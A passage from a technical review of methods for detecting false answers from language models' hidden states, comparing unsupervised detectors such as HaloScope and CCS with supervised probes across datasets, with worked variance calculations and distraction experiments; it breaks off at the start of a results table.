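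Du and colleagues saw this noise when they tested HaloScope on a different random quarter of TruthfulQA. With the LLaMA-2-7b chat model, HaloScope's score fell from 78.6 to 76.4, and the score for semantic entropy fell from 62.2 to 56.6. When they varied the number of unlabelled answers HaloScope learned from, it scored 75.5 with 500 answers and 78.6 with 512, a difference that the twelve extra answers probably don't explain.

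### A hard dataset or an inconsistent detector?

A detector can score low on a dataset because the detector has failed or because true and false answers are hard to tell apart there. SAPLMA helps to distinguish the two cases, since it learned from labels on the same model's answers. If SAPLMA also scores low, the lack of labels is probably not the main problem. Subtracting each unsupervised score from the SAPLMA score in the same row gives these gaps, in points:

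| Dataset | CCS, LLaMA | CCS, Qwen | HaloScope, LLaMA | HaloScope, Qwen | EigenScore, LLaMA | EigenScore, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 11.8 | 13.8 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 32.9 | 28.0 |
| TriviaQA | 23.6 | 29.0 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 14.6 | 20.7 |
| SciQ | 0.2 | 29.6 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 17.7 | 18.3 |
| NQ Open | 0.2 | 16.7 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 10.5 |

HaloScope's worst score was 62.7, on NQ Open with LLaMA, but SAPLMA, a probe trained on full labels, scored only 62.8 on the same answers. Across all eight rows, HaloScope trailed SAPLMA by at most 8.6 points. HaloScope's scores covered a range of 18.6 points and SAPLMA's a range of 20.9, so these results don't show that HaloScope is less consistent than a probe trained on labels.

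The claim fits CCS much better, because CCS's gap ranges from almost zero to almost 30 points and depends on the model. EigenScore also has large gaps, but with both models they are largest on TruthfulQA and smallest on NQ Open. EigenScore misses repeated mistakes, so one would expect it to be weak on TruthfulQA.

A small gap could also mean that SAPLMA did badly. On NQ Open with LLaMA, SAPLMA scored 62.8, while Park and colleagues' own detector, which adds a learned vector to the hidden states, reached 78.0 when they trained it on all the labels. HaloScope scored between 7 and 15 points below this fully labelled detector, and CCS scored between 12 and 33 points below it. HaloScope looks worse in this comparison than it does against SAPLMA, but its gap still varies much less than that of CCS.

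CCS was at a further disadvantage in these tests because it is designed for pairs of opposite answers, and the questions were open-ended. Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, tested it on more suitable data. They took the true and false sentences that Azaria and Mitchell had collected and paired each one with its negation. They used the hidden states of a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and measured accuracy, the percentage of sentences classified correctly.

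| Topic | CCS | MIND | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 67.3 | 51.5 | 84.2 |
| Cities | 51.7 | 53.1 | 95.2 |
| Companies | 57.1 | 53.8 | 87.9 |
| Elements | 71.0 | 44.6 | 84.4 |
| Facts | 79.7 | 54.5 | 93.5 |
| Inventions | 67.6 | 61.4 | 94.9 |

Of the topics tested, cities was the easiest for SAPLMA and the hardest for CCS. The hidden states clearly contained information that distinguished true sentences about cities from false ones, but CCS failed to detect it. The model was the same throughout, so CCS can be unstable even when only the topic changes.

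MIND, the detector trained on continuations of Wikipedia articles, performed close to chance on most topics. However, its classifier is designed to use the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. People had written many of the sentences in this test, and Srey and colleagues used Llama's hidden states instead. The classifier predicted its automatic labels with about 70% accuracy on held-out examples, but this training helped little in detecting which of the test sentences were false.

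### Is the model family responsible?

CCS does not consistently work better with LLaMA models than with Qwen models. On SciQ, the order reversed when Park and colleagues tested a larger model from each family. CCS scored 55.5 with LLaMA-3.1-70b and 80.0 with Qwen-2.5-14b.

The low scores in the two families appear to have different causes. With LLaMA-3.1-70b, both SAPLMA and CCS separated the answers poorly. SAPLMA scored only 58.4, CCS was 3 points lower, and HaloScope did slightly better than either, with 60.3. With Qwen-2.5-7b, SAPLMA scored 81.5, so the hidden states contained information that CCS failed to detect.

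Park and colleagues also repeated part of the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4o, instead of BLEURT, judging which answers were true. On SciQ, CCS then scored 52.7 with LLaMA-3.1-8b and 50.3 with Qwen-2.5-7b. The difference between the models shrank from 25 points to 2.4 because the higher score, 77.1, was not reproduced. That score was CCS's best with either of these two smaller models, and it seems to have depended on how BLEURT marked the answers.

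The new labels also changed HaloScope's scores. On TruthfulQA, its score fell from 70.6 to 63.3 with LLaMA and from 81.3 to 63.4 with Qwen. On SciQ, the two models had been level but were now 10 points apart. HaloScope's gap to SAPLMA was more stable, at 2.6 to 7.4 points in all four relabelled comparisons, while CCS's gap was 9 to 29 points. HaloScope's smaller gap therefore does not depend on BLEURT, although many of the individual scores do.

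### Detectors that don't read hidden states

Perplexity scored 76.3 on TriviaQA with LLaMA and 50.2 with Qwen. SAPLMA's score hardly changed (83.7 and 82.0), so Qwen's true and false answers were not much harder to tell apart than LLaMA's.

Perplexity is arguably not fully independent of hidden states, because the model computes its probabilities from the last of them. SelfCheckGPT is more clearly independent, since it only compares the text of repeated answers, yet it scored 80.2 on TriviaQA with LLaMA and 62.3 with Qwen. Park and colleagues attribute inconsistent results to representations that are not aligned with the task. That may partly explain the variation in CCS, but it can't fully explain variation that also affects a method that doesn't use representations.

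*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found the same instability in detectors for models whose hidden states can't be accessed. It compared measures of disagreement between answers with measures of token uncertainty on seven benchmarks and four models, and the best method changed with both the model and the dataset. Combining the signals helped, and the strongest combined detector was within 5 points of the best method in 20 of 26 comparisons and further behind in the other six.

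### Results from more model families

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested SAPLMA, a supervised probe, on TruthfulQA with twelve models from six families. Its AUROC ranged from 63.4 with Gemma-3-4b to 87.4 with Qwen2.5-72B. This 24-point range is about as wide as that of CCS on SciQ. On HaluBench, SAPLMA's AUROC ranged from 79.2 to 93.5. They ran HaloScope, MIND and EigenScore on only one of the twelve models, so their results can't show whether unsupervised detectors vary more across models than SAPLMA does.

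In other tests, the choice of model hardly matters. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters read answers supplied by the dataset. SAPLMA's AUROC on TruthfulQA was 90.2 with Llama, 91.0 with Mistral and 91.3 with Qwen. How much a detector's results vary between models probably depends on the test.

*DRIFT* (2026) reports HaloScope results for three model families. On TriviaQA, the version that reads the answer scored 77.4 with LLaMA 2, 86.5 with Qwen-2.5 and 70.1 with Gemma-3, a 16-point range. However, the Qwen and Gemma scores are identical to two decimal places on both NQ-Open (85.84) and MMLU-Pro (77.56), which looks like a copying error. The LLaMA 2 score on TriviaQA (77.40) also exactly matches the one Du and colleagues published, so it may not be a new measurement.

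### HaloScope in its own paper and in others

Du and colleagues tested HaloScope on LLaMA-2-7b-chat and OPT-6.7b, using four datasets. The model gets only a question in TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, but also gets a passage to answer from in CoQA and TyDiQA-GP. The CCS scores below are for the version they trained on the model's own answers.

| Dataset | HaloScope, LLaMA-2 | HaloScope, OPT | CCS, LLaMA-2 | CCS, OPT | EigenScore, LLaMA-2 | EigenScore, OPT |
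|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 78.6 | 73.2 | 68.0 | 63.9 | 51.9 | 41.8 |
| TriviaQA | 77.4 | 72.4 | 63.6 | 53.9 | 74.0 | 70.1 |
| CoQA | 76.4 | 77.6 | 51.3 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 60.2 |
| TyDiQA-GP | 94.0 | 81.0 | 80.4 | 64.6 | 46.4 | 56.4 |

The methods differ here much as they do in Park and colleagues' table. HaloScope stayed between 72 and 79 except on TyDiQA-GP, where it scored higher, while CCS ranged from 51 to 80. EigenScore did much better on TriviaQA than on TruthfulQA, as it had with both of Park and colleagues' models. For LLaMA-2 on TruthfulQA, Du and colleagues also trained a classifier on the true labels. It scored 81.0, only 2.4 points above HaloScope.

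HaloScope's TruthfulQA score shows no clear trend with model size. Du and colleagues found that it rose with larger models, to 80.4 with LLaMA-2-13b-chat and 82.4 with OPT-13b, but Park and colleagues found that it fell, from 70.6 to 67.4 for LLaMA and from 81.3 to 74.6 for Qwen.

Other papers report very different scores for HaloScope on the same dataset. One of them, *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency* (2025), used answers the model wrote itself, as Du and Park did. Lee and colleagues used supplied answers, as did Hussain and Kantarcioglu. The last column of the table gives each paper's supervised result. The supervised method is SAPLMA in every paper except Du and colleagues', which uses their own classifier.

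| Source | Model | Answers | HaloScope | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7b-chat | Model's own | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| Park and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8b | Model's own | 70.6 | 78.2 |
| Park and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7b | Model's own | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency* | Qwen2.5-7B | Model's own | 79.3 | 59.7 |
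| Lee and colleagues | Average of three | Supplied | 57.6 | 90.8 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Llama-3.3-70B | Supplied | 50.9 | 75.1 |

The scores from 50.9 to 81.3 come from the same dataset, but they aren't comparable because the models, the answers and sometimes the detector itself were different. The range therefore doesn't measure how unstable one detector is. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that hallucination benchmarks define and measure the problem in substantially different ways, so scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare.

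Supervised scores vary as well. With Qwen-2.5-7b, SAPLMA scored 81.7 in Park and colleagues' test and 59.7 in the other test of that model, where HaloScope beat it by 20 points. Park and colleagues took the most likely answer by default, while the other paper sampled answers with considerable randomness. This difference could matter, as could differences in how they trained the probe. Comparing an unsupervised method with a supervised probe is therefore informative only when both scores come from the same experiment.

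The lowest score in the table is probably weak evidence of how well the original HaloScope works. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their version as measuring reconstruction error, the part of a hidden state left over after removing its main directions of variation. Du and colleagues' score measures the part along those directions. For centred vectors of the same length, a larger part along the main directions leaves a smaller remainder, so the two scores tend to rank answers in opposite orders. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's "MIND" also differs from the original because it takes its pseudo-labels from the model's uncertainty instead of from Wikipedia.

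Some versions of HaloScope use far more labels than the original. *OpenHalDet* uses labelled training answers to choose the number of directions and to decide whether high or low scores indicate hallucination. *SpanUQ* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 82.0 for "HaloScope", but its version is a supervised probe, a logistic regression fitted to compressed hidden states from about 17,000 sequences.

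Lee and colleagues' 57.6 is harder to dismiss because they used the official HaloScope code. Their choice of models is also unlikely to explain the low score. Two of their three models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, are the ones on which HaloScope averaged 76.0 in Park and colleagues' test. Even if HaloScope had scored only 50 on the third, Mistral-7B, it would have averaged about 61 on these two, still well below 76.0. The most obvious remaining difference is that Lee and colleagues had the models read supplied answers instead of writing their own. They say that HaloScope was not designed for this setting and that their result does not call its published scores into question.

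## Why can a method without labels find something other than truth?

A method without labels tends to find whichever pattern is most prominent in the hidden states, and that pattern may not be truth. In Lee and colleagues' tests, HaloScope averaged an AUROC of 0.61, while a simple probe trained on labels averaged 0.95 on the same hidden states. The hidden states therefore contained information about truth that HaloScope mostly failed to extract.

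Park and colleagues trace the problem to how language models learn. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, so its hidden states carry whatever information helps with that, including the topic, language, tone and grammar of the sentence. Azaria and Mitchell's example of the Earth and the sun gives us a reason to expect some information about truth there too, but not to expect truth to stand out more than the topic does.

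For example, Park and colleagues plot the final-layer hidden states of LLaMA-3.1-8b on TruthfulQA in two dimensions, and the true and false answers overlap heavily. But a two-dimensional plot can show only a little of what 4,096 numbers contain, and SAPLMA did much better than chance with the same model and questions. The overlap suggests that truth isn't prominent in the hidden states, but it doesn't show that truth is absent from them.

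### How much of the variation comes from truth?

HaloScope finds the directions along which hidden states vary most. Variation is usually measured by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Some of the variance comes from the difference between true and false answers, and a short calculation shows how much.

Let $\mu_T$ and $\mu_F$ be the average hidden states of the true and the false answers. The difference $\delta = \mu_F - \mu_T$ points along the truth direction, and its length $\|\delta\|$ is the separation between the two groups. As before, $\pi$ is the share of answers that are false. The average of all the answers is $(1-\pi)\mu_T + \pi\mu_F$, so the false average lies $(1-\pi)\|\delta\|$ from it on one side, and the true average lies $\pi\|\delta\|$ from it on the other. Squaring these distances and weighting each by the size of its group gives the variance that truth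 adds:

$$\pi(1-\pi)^2\|\delta\|^2 + (1-\pi)\pi^2\|\delta\|^2 = \pi(1-\pi)\|\delta\|^2$$

The same result holds for all directions at once if it is written with covariance matrices, which record the variance along every direction:

$$\Sigma_{\text{total}} = \Sigma_{\text{within}} + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^\top$$

Here $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ is the variation among answers of the same kind, averaged over the two groups.

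Suppose the answers within each group have a variance of 1 along the truth direction, the separation is 1.4, and half of the answers are false. The total variance along the truth direction is then 1 + 0.25 × 1.4² = 1.49. Suppose also that the questions cover many topics, and that the answers have a variance of 10 along a topic direction that is at right angles to the truth direction and unrelated to whether an answer is true. The first singular vector will then point along the topic direction. If both groups follow bell-shaped curves, a detector that used the truth direction would have an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.5 for one that used the topic direction.

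In this example, truth would be the largest source of variance only if the separation exceeded 6, and at that distance true and false answers would almost never overlap. A difference can therefore be easy to detect with labels even when it is far from the largest source of variance.

Using more than one direction helps only partly. HaloScope multiplies the squared position along each direction by that direction's singular value, which is proportional to the square root of the variance. If it used both directions in this example, the topic direction would contribute about 17 times as much to the average score as the truth direction.

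The example is idealised, because a question's topic is usually related to whether the model's answer is true. If a model makes more mistakes about chemistry than about geography, a topic direction will also carry some information about which answers are false. A detector could then score well by recognising chemistry questions.

### What if half of the answers are false?

HaloScope also squares each answer's position, which causes trouble even if the first singular vector happens to be the truth direction. With a variance of $\sigma^2$ within each group, the average squared position is $\sigma^2 + (1-\pi)^2\|\delta\|^2$ for false answers and $\sigma^2 + \pi^2\|\delta\|^2$ for true ones. The difference between them is

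$$\left[(1-\pi)^2 - \pi^2\right]\|\delta\|^2 = (1-2\pi)\,\|\delta\|^2$$

This is positive when false answers are a minority, zero when they make up half the total, and negative when they are the majority. The table uses the numbers from the previous example, with a separation of 1.4 between the groups and a variance of 1 within each. The AUROC is calculated from the squared position along the truth direction, again assuming a bell-shaped distribution within each group.

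| Share of false answers | Distance of false average from centre | Distance of true average from centre | Average squared position, false | Average squared position, true | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.26 | 0.14 | 2.59 | 1.02 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.98 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.18 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.98 | 1.18 | 1.96 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 1.26 | 1.02 | 2.59 | 0.31 |

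Without squaring, the AUROC would be 0.84 in every row, but only labels could show which end of the direction was false.

The squared score works best when false answers are rare, but the truth direction is then harder to find because rare false answers add little variance. In this example, the difference between true and false answers adds 0.18 to the variance at a 10% error rate and 0.49 at a 50% error rate.

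Error rates differ across models and datasets, so by this calculation HaloScope's results should differ too. Du and colleagues assume that most answers are true, and their experiments don't vary the share of false ones, so they don't show whether the predicted reversal occurs.

The calculation seems to leave something out. In a small test by Lee and colleagues, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gave false answers to 370 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions, or 45%. At that rate the idealised AUROC would be about 0.53, but HaloScope scored 0.813 on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B in Park and colleagues' test. The two tests may have used different versions of the model or marked answers differently, but the gap is large, so HaloScope must have been using some other difference between true and false answers. For instance, false answers may have been more scattered than true ones, or may have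 come mostly from a few unusual kinds of question.

HaloScope's 100 labelled pairs probably help here, because they let Du and colleagues choose a layer where truth, or something correlated with it, happens to be prominent, and include enough directions to reach it. But HaloScope always uses the top $k$ directions, so it can't use the fifth without the first four. Du and colleagues' version also can't reverse its score when most answers are false, although the version in *OpenHalDet* can.

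Du and colleagues' own comparisons give mixed support to the variance argument. Using several directions worked better than using one, as expected if the direction with the most variance is rarely the one that tracks truth. But giving more weight to the directions with the most variance improved the AUROC in all four of their comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.8 points. If those directions had contained only topic and style, this weighting should have made the results worse. The improvements are small, but they suggest that some of the highest-variance directions do carry information about truth in answers the model wrote itself.

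### How prominent is truth in real hidden states?

Lee and colleagues measured this directly in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used three datasets that contain both true and false text: TruthfulQA (4,135 examples), the dialogue part of the HaluEval benchmark (20,000), and FaithDial, another dialogue dataset (5,848). They ran each model on the examples and recorded the last token's hidden state. They then estimated the truth direction from four-fifths of the examples and tested it on the rest.

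On average, the true and false groups were about 1.5 standard deviations apart along the truth direction, close to the 1.4 in the worked example. This direction accounted for less than 3% of the total variance, which is far from dominant but may still be much more than the average direction's share. With about 4,000 directions, the average share is about 0.025%, and 3% would be more than a hundred times that.

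The table gives the AUROC of probes that used different parts of the hidden state, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| What the probe used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Truth direction only | 0.834 |
| Truth direction and four others | 0.891 |
| All directions | 0.928 |
| All directions, with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| All directions except the truth direction | 0.499 |

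The probe in the last row must fall to chance once the truth direction is removed, whatever the hidden states contain. Removing the direction makes the average true answer and the average false answer coincide. The loss of a logistic regression is then lowest when all the weights are zero, so the probe gives every answer the same score. A non-linear classifier might still find a difference, for example in how widely the two groups scatter. The last row is therefore weak evidence that the direction is necessary for detection, although Lee and colleagues present it as such. The first row is better evidence that the direction matters, because it shows that a single direction is enough for an AUROC of 0.834.

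The experiment most relevant to HaloScope compared ways of choosing directions. Lee and colleagues reduced each hidden state to five numbers and trained a probe on them with labels. The AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.795 with the five directions of greatest variance, and 0.926 when they used labels to choose directions that separate the group averages. With the 100 directions of greatest variance, it was 0.925. So nearly all of the usable information about truth lay within the top hundred directions, but a good part of it lay outside the top five. Du and colleagues tried at most ten directions for HaloScope.

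Even the 0.795 depended on labels, because the probe used them to learn how to combine the five numbers. Without labels, scores on the three datasets were much lower, between 0.58 and 0.66 for HaloScope and between 0.52 and 0.56 for CCS.

The squared score may partly explain HaloScope's low results. A dataset with one true and one false answer to each question has an error rate of 50%, the worst case in the calculation above. A difference in scatter between the two groups could still have helped, but Lee and colleagues found little sign of one. On TruthfulQA, the variances along each group's main directions followed almost the same pattern, with a correlation of at least 0.96.

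This might also explain why HaloScope does so much better when models write their own answers. Error rates vary in that case, and false answers may be concentrated in certain kinds of question. This explanation is untested, and Lee and colleagues caution that their measurements apply only to supplied answers.

### Do contrast pairs solve the problem?

CCS should avoid the topic problem, because its two completions, "Yes" and "No", belong to the same question. The topic adds the same thing to both hidden states, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The difference keeps only the features that change between the two completions, and truth is one of them.

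Truth still has to be the most prominent of those features. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show why with a line of algebra. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" hidden states along some direction, after CCS has subtracted the average of each group. Then

$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = E(X^2) + E(Y^2) - 2E(XY)$$

where $E$ means the average over all the questions. The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which is what the confidence part of the CCS loss rewards. The last term makes the variance larger when the two positions have opposite signs, which is what the consistency part rewards. CCS therefore favours directions along which the two completions differ most, much as HaloScope favours directions along which answers differ most. This fits the earlier finding that Burns and colleagues' simpler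 method, which uses only variance, was almost as accurate as CCS.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't identify truth by itself. Take any property $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question has an even number of words. Now define a probe by

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i) \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

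The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is also zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though it answers "Yes" to every question with an even number of words. A further theorem shows that, for any probe and any property of this kind, another probe has the same loss but sorts the questions by that property.

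Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems prove only that such probes exist as mathematical functions. CCS trains a linear probe, and a model's hidden states may have no direction that tracks the number of words in this way. Experiments are needed to test whether real training finds the wrong property.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

In their best-known experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Each text contained a review followed by a statement that its sentiment was "positive" or "negative". They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the texts and "Shed" to the end of the others, and trained each method 50 times from different starting points.

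The unsupervised methods identified sentiment well without the extra words, but adding them reduced accuracy to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" texts from "Shed" texts with 100% accuracy. A supervised probe still identified sentiment well, so the hidden states still contained that information.

Laurito and colleagues suggest that the extra word affects the result because models also represent combinations of features. Without these combinations, the word's effect ought to cancel out, since both completions of a review end in it. As an invented example, suppose the hidden states have the positions below along some direction.

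| End of the text | Position | After subtracting the "positive" and "negative" averages | After doing so separately for each extra word |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| negative. Banana | −1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The "positive" texts average 0.5 and the "negative" texts average −0.5. CCS subtracts these averages, which leaves the numbers in the third column. The two completions of each review then lie on opposite sides of zero, so a probe along this direction can have a very low loss. It will label every "Banana" review positive and every "Shed" review negative.

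Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distraction than random fruit. Before the model's completion, they inserted a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". Only one of the two completions agrees with Alice, so agreement with her differs between them, just as truth does. With Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's sentiment poorly.

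The probes may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice. Either way, the probes had found something other than the answer to the question.

The strength of the effect depended on the model. A single mention of Alice's opinion was enough to produce it with Chinchilla and Google's T5-11B. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, Alice had to repeat her opinion several times. When the task was to identify a text's topic, two of the unsupervised methods gave mostly correct answers with Chinchilla despite the added "Banana" or "Shed".

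In another experiment, the prompt said that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company, but it did not include her opinion on the text. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for company texts while doing well on other texts. The other unsupervised methods were mostly unaffected. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result with three other models, where CCS stayed accurate.

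CCS also failed on the same task with the ordinary prompt, which had no misleading character. With T5-11B, it was only about 60% accurate on texts that weren't about companies and much better on texts that were. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the probe had mostly learned to recognise companies. This resembles the topic example above, although half of the texts they used were about companies, which made that topic unusually prominent.

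### Is it enough that a statement and its negation disagree?

According to Farquhar and colleagues, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and argue that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found truth.

A probe that tracked common belief could have as low a loss as one that tracked truth, because if most people accept a statement, most will reject its negation. The two probes would agree on most everyday questions but disagree on those in TruthfulQA, where the popular answer is often wrong and people would most want a detector.

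Srey and colleagues' results for sentences about cities are consistent with this concern, because CCS stayed close to chance even with pairs of statements and their negations. The experiment doesn't show what CCS found instead.

Burns has replied that a model may contain only a few truth-like features, so people could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many political parties, religions, famous people and others helps a model predict internet text. Each set of beliefs would be roughly consistent, so stricter consistency tests might not exclude it. The disagreement remains open because neither side has counted such features in a real model.

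### Can a method remove the distraction?

Laurito and colleagues propose a repair called cluster normalisation. It assumes that a distraction such as an extra word divides the data into visible groups, and it removes the effect of each group before training:

1. For each question, average the hidden states of the two completions. Truth should largely cancel out in this average, while anything the completions share remains.
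2. Sort the questions into clusters with similar averages, using a standard algorithm that needs no labels.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the average "positive" vector from the "positive" vectors and the average "negative" vector from the "negative" ones, and rescale.
4. Train CCS, or another unsupervised probe, on the result.

In the last column of the invented example, every position along the misleading direction becomes zero once each extra word has its own averages. The difference between right and wrong completions remains because each cluster contains both positive and negative reviews.

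Laurito and colleagues tested the method on film reviews with Mistral-7B. The numbers are accuracies averaged over 50 training runs. "Top direction" is Burns and colleagues' simpler method.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | Top direction | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
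| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | Top direction | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Three of the four results improved greatly, which is good evidence that the distraction had caused much of the failure. The supervised probe still scored 8 to 17 points higher. The method also did not make the results less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

The results with Alice were milder than those Farquhar and colleagues had reported. With ordinary normalisation, most CCS probes classified the review's sentiment at close to chance accuracy, but only a few predicted Alice's opinion. Apparently, a distraction can prevent a probe from detecting truth even when the probe does not detect the distraction itself.

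Cluster normalisation works only if the texts cluster by the distracting feature and not by truth. Random words are an easy case because they split the texts into two distinct groups. A feature that varies gradually, such as how formal an answer sounds, might not form clusters. If all the questions in a cluster had the same right answer, subtracting that cluster's averages would also remove information about truth.

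### Distractions already present in the data

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether the problem arises in less artificial settings. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, they compared CCS and similar probes with methods that prompt the model for an answer. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 8B.

Canavan and colleagues took school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a distraction to one of the two solutions, chosen at random. When the distraction was a character in the prompt agreeing with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense changed most by less than 2. These differences fit the idea that more prominent distractions lower accuracy more, but the study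 infers prominence from the loss of accuracy and doesn't measure it separately.

The next test used LIAR, a collection of political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Each statement already had a political leaning, so the researchers did not have to insert anything, and in this dataset the leaning was uncorrelated with accuracy. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's predictions matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many high-variance directions instead of relying on one, and these did not do reliably well on the other tests.

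Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose the layer and to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's direction meant "true". A user without labels would probably get worse results. The prompting methods often failed too, so the difficulty isn't limited to methods that read hidden states.

They also varied the proportion of correct solutions in the training data. The subtraction step in CCS should remove truth if the solutions are all correct or all incorrect. CCS got much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but when all were incorrect, it did as well as with a balanced set, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising, and the effect of the subtraction can't explain it.

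The case where nearly everything is correct matters more in practice, because people mostly use models that are usually right. Canavan and colleagues tested whether methods could tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones when 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. No unsupervised method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The best result came from a probe trained with labels on a much easier task, deciding which of two numbers is larger. The probe reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

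Methods without labels can still work. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a method that searches for true/false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Canavan and colleagues reported that, with small training sets, training a model on these labels worked as well as training it on correct ones.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also includes a task designed to be impossible, to find the method's limits. The model had to judge which of two poems was better, and the "right" answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun. The method failed because the model's concept of a good poem did not involve the sun. Truth is a more natural concept than a preference for poems about the sun, and language models clearly represent something related to it. Whether a method without labels can find it depends on what else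 is prominent in the same hidden states.

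## Do hidden states record truth, or only whether the model is recalling something?

How much a model has learned about the subject of a question could also be more prominent in its hidden states than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored information. If so, a detector can catch false answers that the model gives because it lacks information, but will be worse at catching those it gives because it recalls something misleading.

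A model that has learned almost nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". Cheang and colleagues call this an unassociated hallucination, a false answer produced with little learned information about the subject. By contrast, text on the internet often mentions Barack Obama alongside Chicago. This association helps a model name the city where his political career began, but it can also lead the model to name Chicago as his birthplace, which is an associated hallucination. If the same association produces both answers, the hidden states behind them may look much the same.

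### Sorting the errors

To test this, Cheang and colleagues took facts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth from Wikidata, a public database. They turned these facts into unfinished sentences such as "The name of the father of [person] is". LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 each completed 12,293 of these sentences.

Cheang and colleagues then sorted the false answers into two groups. They reran each prompt while blocking later tokens from attending to the person's name, and measured how much this changed the model's next-token probabilities. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

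| Model | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

About 85% of the errors were unassociated, but the share depended heavily on how well known the person was. Cheang and colleagues divided people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. For the least popular group, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For the most popular group, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated hallucinations made up nearly a third of the errors.

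The method measures how much an answer depends on a name, which is not quite the same as whether the model has stored information about the person. Fathers often share a surname with their children, so a model could predict that Brenda Johnston's father was also a Johnston without learning anything about her. Blocking her name would change that prediction too.

Cheang and colleagues then compared the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model answered. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In LLaMA's early layers, the average similarity within each group was about 0.9. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and for associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated ones. They attribute this difference to information about the person, which moves each vector in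 its own direction. Without that information, the vectors continue to reflect the prompts' shared wording.

Some similarity between correct answers and associated hallucinations was inevitable, because errors were classed as associated if they depended on the name. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also disrupted the hidden states directly, at the name and at the last token. Both disruptions strongly affected correct answers and associated hallucinations, but affected unassociated hallucinations much less.

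### Do labels solve the problem?

Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each type of error, using 1,000 correct and 1,000 false answers, and tested each probe on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROC for these probes and for two methods that use only the model's output.

| Method | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
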